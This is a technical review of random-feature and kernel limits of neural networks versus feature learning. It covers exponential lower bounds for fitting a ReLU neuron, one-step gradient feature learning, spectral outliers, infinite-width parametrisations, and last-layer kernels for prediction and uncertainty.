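In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) studied how many random features a linear readout needs to approximate one ReLU neuron, $\max(0,\,w^*\cdot x+b^*)$, when the inputs are standard Gaussians in $d$ dimensions. Gradient descent on a single trainable neuron learns this target efficiently by turning the neuron's weights towards $w^*$, at least without the bias, which existing proofs usually omit. A readout on frozen neurons can only combine their outputs and cannot change their directions.

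Fixed random features are a handicap even for a linear target $w^*\cdot x$ with $\|w^*\|=1$. If the features are $r$ random linear functions of the input, the readout can only produce directions in a random $r$-dimensional subspace. On average, that subspace contains a fraction $r/d$ of the squared length of $w^*$, so the mean squared error is $1-r/d$. Learning this one direction therefore takes about $d$ random features, as many as there are input dimensions.

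For a ReLU neuron the cost becomes exponential. The theorem covers any features that start with a random linear transformation of the input, including the last hidden layer of a random network of any depth, unless the features themselves are exponentially large. For some bias $b^*$ and every $w^*$ of length $d^3$, it is almost certain that any readout with a mean squared error of at most 1/50 satisfies

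$$r\cdot\max_i|w_i|\ \ge\ \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4},$$

where $w_i$ are the readout weights and $c$ is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest readout weight must be exponential in $d$.

The proof uses the functions $\psi(w\cdot x)$, where $\psi$ is a triangle wave between −1 and 1 with period 4 and $w$ ranges over all vectors of norm $d$. When $d=100$, one standard deviation of $w\cdot x$ spans 25 periods. Waves in different directions are nearly uncorrelated because their ups and downs cancel. A fixed function cannot correlate well with many nearly uncorrelated waves, so its average squared correlation with a wave in a random direction is exponentially small.

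A readout is a weighted sum of $r$ fixed functions, so its correlation with a typical wave is at most about $r\cdot\max_i|w_i|$ times an exponentially small number. Unless that product is exponentially large, the readout does hardly better than predicting zero. But the wave is a sum of a constant and about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons, one for each corner, which share the weight vector $w$ and differ only in their biases. If the readout could closely fit every one of these neurons, adding the fits would reproduce the wave, so it must fail on at least one neuron. The random weights have no preferred direction, so the failure doesn't depend on the direction of $w$.

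The theorem concerns very precise fits. Dividing everything by $d^3$ gives a neuron with weights of length 1 and a root-mean-square error of $0.14/d^3$, which is about one part in seven million for $d=100$. At coarser accuracy, a number of features polynomial in $d$ can be enough, because a low-degree polynomial approximates a ReLU fairly well. Yehudai and Shamir also prove a version for arbitrary features, including those of the NTK, but there they show only that some neuron is hard to fit, not that there is such a neuron in every direction.

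### What one gradient step changes

The theorem says nothing about how quickly training the hidden layer helps. In 2022, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked this out for the smallest possible amount of training. Their network has one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x),$$

where the hidden weight vectors $u_j$ have length about 1 and the readout weights $a_j$ have variance $1/N$. The inputs are standard Gaussians, and the target is $g(\beta\cdot x)$ plus noise, for one unknown direction $\beta$ of length 1. They take a single gradient step on the hidden weights, discard the old readout, and fit a new one by ridge regression on $n$ fresh examples. The result is regression with the empirical conjugate kernel of a slightly trained network.

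In the proportional regime, where the sample size, network width and input dimension grow in proportion, a linear model on frozen random features has a test error of at least the mean square of the target's nonlinear part. The same lower bound holds for the NTK and for smooth kernels that depend only on the inner product or the distance between inputs.

The step moves all the neurons along nearly the same line:

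$$u_j\ \to\ u_j+\eta\,\mu_1\,a_j\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i\Big),\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb E[Z\phi(Z)].$$

The formula has this form because the network's initial output is close to zero, which makes the error on example $i$ roughly $y_i$, and because we can replace the activation's slope with its average, $\mu_1$. The vector in brackets points along $\beta$, apart from noise that shrinks as $n/d$ grows. Each neuron therefore receives the same learned direction, multiplied by its own random number $a_j$.

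Since $a_j$ is about $1/\sqrt N$, a learning rate $\eta$ that stays constant as $N$ grows moves each neuron by only about $1/\sqrt N$. These shifts all point the same way, so together they make the layer noticeably more sensitive to $\beta\cdot x$. Ba and colleagues proved that for odd activations this lowers the test error at any ratio of examples to neurons to dimensions, though the gain shrinks as the layer gets wider. But the neurons remain nearly orthogonal, so Gaussian equivalence still holds and the error cannot go below the linear floor.

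A gradient step with learning rate proportional to $\sqrt N$ changes each neuron's weight vector by an amount comparable to its length. The input to neuron $j$ is then roughly $\kappa_j s+\xi_j$, where $s=\beta\cdot x$, the coefficient $\kappa_j$ is proportional to $a_j$, and $\xi_j=u_j\cdot x$ behaves like Gaussian noise of variance 1. Averaging over many neurons with similar $\kappa$ removes the noise and leaves a nonlinear function of $s$ alone. Before the step, a typical neuron's $\kappa_j$ was only about $1/\sqrt d$, so no group of neurons could produce such a function.

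The error function is one example. As used for Williams's kernel, $\mathrm{erf}(z)$ is the average sign of $z$ plus noise of variance 1/2. Adding $\xi$ triples the noise variance to 3/2, so the average of $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa s+\xi)$ is $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa s/\sqrt3)$. If the target is $\mathrm{erf}(s)$, neurons with $\kappa=\sqrt3$ reproduce it exactly. Because the $a_j$ are random, some neurons have about the right $\kappa$, and the new readout can use them. The target's mean square is 0.465, of which 0.040 is nonlinear, so a fixed kernel's error cannot fall below 0.040. After the large step, the error falls in proportion to $d/n$ and drops below 0.040 with enough data.

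The guarantee requires an activation suited to the target. It also holds for a tanh network learning a tanh target, but other pairs may need more than one step. The target must have a linear part too. If $g$ is even, such as $g(s)=s^2$, the average of $y_i x_i$ contains only noise, so the leading term of the gradient gives no information about the target's direction.

### Outlier eigenvalues

Because every neuron moves along the same line, the gradient step adds a rank-one matrix to the hidden weights. In a simpler case, we add $\theta\,p\,q^\top$, where $p$ and $q$ are unit vectors, to an $N\times N$ matrix of independent Gaussians with variance $1/N$. For large $N$, the singular values of the Gaussian matrix fill the range from 0 to 2. If $\theta\le1$, the largest singular value stays at 2 after the addition, and its right singular vector is nearly orthogonal to $q$. If $\theta>1$, one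 singular value separates from the rest, called the bulk, and moves to $\theta+1/\theta$. The squared cosine between its right singular vector and $q$ is $1-1/\theta^2$. For $\theta=2$, the outlier is at 2.5 and the squared cosine is 0.75.

An outlier can therefore mark a direction the network has learned, and it appears only above a threshold. In 2023, Wang, Engel and colleagues looked for this pattern in fully trained networks in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*. They trained both layers of a tanh network with 1,500 hidden neurons on 2,000 examples with 1,000 input variables, changing only the training method between runs. The target was a smooth ReLU of $\beta\cdot x$ plus a small term that depends on the squared length of $x$.

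| Training | Learning rate | Test error | Eigenvalues of the kernel after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | Bulk and one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |
| Regression with the initial NTK | – | 0.319 | Fixed |

The two networks whose spectra changed did better than the fixed kernel, and the other two did worse. When Wang and colleagues varied SGD's learning rate, the largest eigenvalue separated from the bulk only above a threshold. Above that threshold, the leading singular vector of the weights aligned with $\beta$, and the leading eigenvector of the conjugate kernel matrix aligned with the training targets.

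They also proved that the bulk survives training if only the hidden layer learns, the layer is wide enough relative to the data, and the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, the sum of the squared changes in the kernel matrix's entries stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of examples. The matrix for $n$ examples has $n$ eigenvalues, so when $n$ is large, a change of bounded size can't noticeably shift a sizeable fraction of them. It can still move one eigenvalue a long way, so the theorem doesn't rule out outliers.

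With Adam, many eigenvalues leave the bulk and form a heavy tail. Other researchers had found heavy-tailed weight matrices in networks that generalise well, but a heavy tail alone does not show that a network has learned. Drawing the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution produces one before training, and one trained network with a heavy tail had a test error of 1.48. The large eigenvalues matter only if they belong to useful directions. For a target that depended on five directions, the top 100 eigenvectors of the weights matched those directions much better after Adam than after SGD or gradient descent, and the Adam network generalised best.

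The pattern partly carries over to real data. A small convolutional network trained to separate two classes of CIFAR images reached 79 percent accuracy with gradient descent, 84 percent with SGD and 86.4 percent with Adam. Gradient descent left the spectrum of the network's NTK unchanged. No new outlier appeared in any of the three cases, because the spectrum already had outliers at the start. When the language model BERT was fine-tuned to classify tweets as positive or negative, the largest eigenvalue of its conjugate kernel first fell and then rose, while the corresponding eigenvector aligned increasingly with the labels.

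### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

One could conclude that networks learn features only because their width is finite. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that the way the weights and the learning rate scale with width decides the matter. For one hidden layer, compare two networks:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x),$$

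where all weights start as standard Gaussians. The first uses a constant learning rate $\eta$ and the second uses $\eta N$. Correcting an error $e$ at $x$ changes $u_j$ by $-\eta\,e\,v_j\,\phi'(u_j\cdot x)\,x$ in the second network and by $1/\sqrt N$ times as much in the first. As $N$ grows, the hidden neurons of the first network stop moving, which is the NTK limit. Those of the second keep moving by a finite amount, so the conjugate kernel changes at every step.

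But the second network's initial output is a sum of $N$ random terms divided by $N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows, so the network has no Gaussian process prior over its outputs.

Yang and Hu studied every way of scaling the initial variances, layer multipliers and learning rate as powers of the width. They proved that if training neither blows up nor leaves the function unchanged, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The default scaling in common software gives a fixed kernel. The result assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with the width.

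For deeper networks, the maximal update parametrisation keeps the usual weight variance of $1/N$ between hidden layers and rescales the first and last layers. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that it is maximal because a larger multiplier on any layer would make the activations or their changes grow without bound. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends these limits to adaptive optimisers and general architectures.

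Feature-learning limits have no closed formula like the arc-cosine kernel. The neurons in a wide layer remain approximately independent copies of one random variable throughout training, and computing the limit requires following that variable's distribution through every step. Yang and Hu did this for learning word vectors from text and recognising new handwritten characters from a few examples, two tasks that depend on reusable features. The feature-learning limit outperformed the NNGP and NTK baselines. It also outperformed finite networks, whose performance approached the limit's as they widened. In the NTK limit, the word vectors were essentially random after training.

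### Bayesian networks that rescale their kernel

Data can also change the kernel if the width grows in proportion to the number of examples. Li and Sompolinsky solved this case in 2021 for deep networks with the identity as their activation and weights drawn from the Bayesian posterior. With one hidden layer, the argument is short. Let

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N v_j\,\frac{u_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d},$$

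with standard Gaussian weights. For a fixed readout, $f$ is a Gaussian process with kernel $sK$, where $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'/d$ is the NNGP kernel and $s=\frac1N\sum_j v_j^2$. The prior density of $s$ is proportional to $s^{N/2-1}e^{-Ns/2}$, which is sharply peaked at 1. Given $s$, the density of $n$ noise-free targets is proportional to $s^{-n/2}\,e^{-y^\top K^{-1}y/(2s)}$.

For fixed $n$ and growing $N$, the first density dominates, so $s$ stays at 1 and we recover the NNGP posterior. With $n=\alpha N$, the two densities compete. Their product peaks at

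$$s=\frac{1-\alpha+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+4\alpha t}}{2},\qquad t=\frac1n\,y^\top K^{-1}y.$$

The number $t$ measures how large the targets are compared with a typical draw from the prior, which has $t\approx1$ and $s=1$. If $t=4$, the kernel grows by a factor of 1.23 with ten neurons per example and by a factor of 2 with one.

This adaptation is mild because the factor $s$ scales all similarities equally. The kernel doesn't become more sensitive to a useful direction, whereas it does after Ba and colleagues' large step. The factor cancels from the noise-free average prediction $k(x)^\top K^{-1}y$ and only multiplies the variance. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it acts like changing the ridge from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/s$. With several outputs, $s$ becomes a matrix of inner products between their readout weights, so the targets for one output can affect the predictions for another. For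 nonlinear activations the calculation is only approximate, because the output is no longer Gaussian once the readout is fixed.

### Does it matter that kernel limits don't learn features?

AI alignment researchers have argued about what these results mean for predicting how networks behave. If large networks behaved like their kernels, their architecture and initial weights would be enough to predict how they generalise.

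Critics of the kernel picture say that it leaves out feature learning, the most important thing networks do. In the NTK limit, a hidden neuron that detects cars would have to exist by chance at initialisation. Transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task adapts to another with less data, would also lose most of its value. The first task would leave behind only a different starting function, which would help if its values happened to correlate with the new targets and hurt if we flipped the sign of those targets.

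One reply is that a feature can be a weighted sum over many neurons, which might change by a finite amount, as the network's output does, even if each neuron barely changes. The critics accept this but answer that almost all such sums barely change and that the kernel for the next task stays exactly the same. The mathematics supports them on this narrower question.

Another reply is that hidden layers can stay random, but that this doesn't matter much. On this view, feature learning is compression, which lets a narrow network represent a function that would otherwise need a very wide random layer, without changing which functions the network tends to learn. Defenders point to Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD mostly reaches functions that are also likely under random weights, and to the lack of consistent evidence across many tasks that trained networks beat their own kernels by a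 wide margin. Critics answer that widening a frozen layer, redrawing all the weights until they fit, and running SGD are three different procedures, and there is no obvious reason they should tend to produce the same functions.

The single-direction target contradicts the compression view. With $n$ proportional to $d$, widening the random layer never takes the error below the linear floor, but one large gradient step can. Feature learning there reduces the amount of data the network needs as well as its size. Because the target is artificial, this doesn't settle how often the advantage matters in practice.

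The two sides also disagreed about simplicity. A method that learns all simple patterns efficiently must make every simple function likely, which doesn't follow from likely functions being simple. Fixed random features seem to lack this property, since $d+1$ numbers completely describe Yehudai and Shamir's neuron, but fitting it precisely requires exponentially many features or exponentially large weights.

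Some of the disagreement is about whether real models are wide enough to have stopped learning features. The default scaling leads to a kernel at infinite width, but the theory alone doesn't settle the question for a particular large model. The defenders also noted that researchers had tested kernels mainly on small tasks, because large tasks take too much computation.

### The kernel of a trained last layer

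*Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* compares versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 359 tweets labelled positive or negative. Test accuracy with a trained readout was 57.8 percent on random weights and 86.3 percent on pretrained weights. The pretrained hidden layers had clearly learned something useful, but this is only partial evidence about the kernel, because a random network of GPT-2's finite width is not the same as its infinite-width kernel.

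Fine-tuning all layers of the pretrained model gave 83.7 percent, less than training the readout alone. It reached 99.9 percent on the training tweets, a sign of overfitting on such a small set.

After training, the inner products of a network's last-hidden-layer activations still define an empirical conjugate kernel. Regression with this kernel amounts to retraining the readout on the learned features. The main experiments in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* compute this kernel and the empirical NTK from trained networks, to test whether the conjugate kernel can replace the NTK, which requires derivatives with respect to every weight.

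For smooth functions of one variable, it mostly can. In 100 runs of an experiment fitting tanh networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to functions such as $e^{\sin(2\pi x)}$, the two kernels had similar test errors, both well below those of the networks they came from. In a separate test that used tanh networks to sort points in a square into two classes, even kernels from barely trained networks did better than the networks at the end of training.

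For the smooth functions, solving for the readout weights directly, without forming the kernel table, reduced the error by several more orders of magnitude. Forming the table multiplies the feature matrix by its transpose, which squares the singular values, so a useful pattern with a relative size of $10^{-9}$ shrinks to $10^{-18}$ and is lost to double-precision rounding errors. The direct method is practical only for the conjugate kernel, because the NTK has one feature for every weight in the network.

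Most of the advantage disappeared with ReLU. The NTK's features include the activation's derivative, which is discontinuous for ReLU, and the NTK made the worst predictions of the three methods. The conjugate kernel, whose features are continuous, did slightly better than the trained network.

These tests concern predictions. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) asked whether the last layer is also enough to estimate a network's uncertainty. Their method linearizes the trained network around its final weights and puts a Gaussian prior on changes to those weights. This gives a Gaussian process whose mean is the trained network. Its covariance is the trained network's NTK if all the weights may change, or the network's conjugate kernel if only the readout may change.

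They first compared the kernels of random networks by the probability each assigns to the training targets. With width and data growing in proportion and a suitable ridge, both kernels approach the best possible value as the layers get wider. The conjugate kernel does worse when there are far more examples than neurons and almost no noise, since $N$ features cannot fit many more than $N$ targets. In the networks they trained, however, the conjugate kernel ended up with the better value.

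They then used the sample-then-optimize method to sample from both Gaussian processes for large trained networks. The score in the table is the probability that a wrongly classified test example has a higher predicted variance than a correctly classified one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Network and data | Score, all layers | Score, last layer | Time, all layers | Time, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
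| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 7.6 min | 0.6 min |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 7.4 min | 0.6 min |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 22.0 h | 10.7 h |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.842 | 0.823 | 2.55 h | 0.26 h |

For GPT-2, the scores differ by no more than the variation between runs, and the last-layer method needed 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71. On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble scored 0.920 but took almost 48 hours. But for a small network trained on pictures of clothing, the last-layer method was clearly worse at flagging images of handwritten digits as unfamiliar, scoring 0.887 against 0.946.

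Wilson and colleagues conclude that a network's uncertainty comes mainly from how it uses its features and much less from the features themselves. However, both kernels they compare come from trained networks, so even the last-layer kernel depends on what the earlier layers learned. The result does not suggest that random features would do as well.

The last-layer uncertainty estimate also depends partly on when training stops. ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so if the features were fully independent, training to convergence would lead every random start to the same readout, and the estimated uncertainty would be zero. The sampled readouts differ because the trained features vary very little in many directions, and gradient descent stops before it has corrected the readout along them.
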